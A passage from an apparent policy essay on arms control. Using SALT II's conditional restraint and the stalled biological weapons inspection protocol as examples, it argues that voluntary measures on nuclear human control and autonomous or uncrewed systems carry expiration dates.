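MacCarthy and Schonander interpret the Lima statement as two separate decisions that happened to match. In their view, the governments negotiated when and how to announce human control over nuclear use, not whether to practice it. Neither made its policy conditional on the other's, so neither would have a reason to drop its own just because the other did.

SALT II is an example of conditional parallel restraint. After the treaty failed in the Senate, the Reagan administration said it would not undercut the treaty's limits as long as the Soviet Union did the same. The arrangement lasted past the end of 1985, when the treaty would have expired. By then each side had accused the other of violations, and in November 1986 the United States exceeded one of the limits. Several years of restraint without a treaty in force is a respectable result, but SALT II set limits on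 missiles that could be counted, whereas parallel promises of human control would contain no such numbers.

#### When voluntary measures replace law

Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, argue that binding and non-binding rules can undermine as well as complement each other. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons illustrates the danger. In 1995 its parties began negotiating a protocol to add the inspections it lacked. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose secrets without catching violators. The parties then held regular meetings at which experts compared national laws and laboratory safety, and more than two decades later the treaty still had no inspections.

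The United States had already rejected the protocol, so the meetings did not cause its failure. But they may have made its absence easier to accept, since governments could point to continuing work. The talks on autonomous weapons carry the same risk now that the parties have put off deciding whether their text will be binding.

Voluntary measures are worth adopting before a treaty exists, because a collision or an intrusion could happen in the meantime. Governments could give each voluntary arrangement an expiration date, as negotiators did with the missile treaties. A code for uncrewed vessels might run for three years, after which the parties would have to renew it, revise it or make it binding. By then, they would have three years of incident reports showing which rules crews and software had followed.
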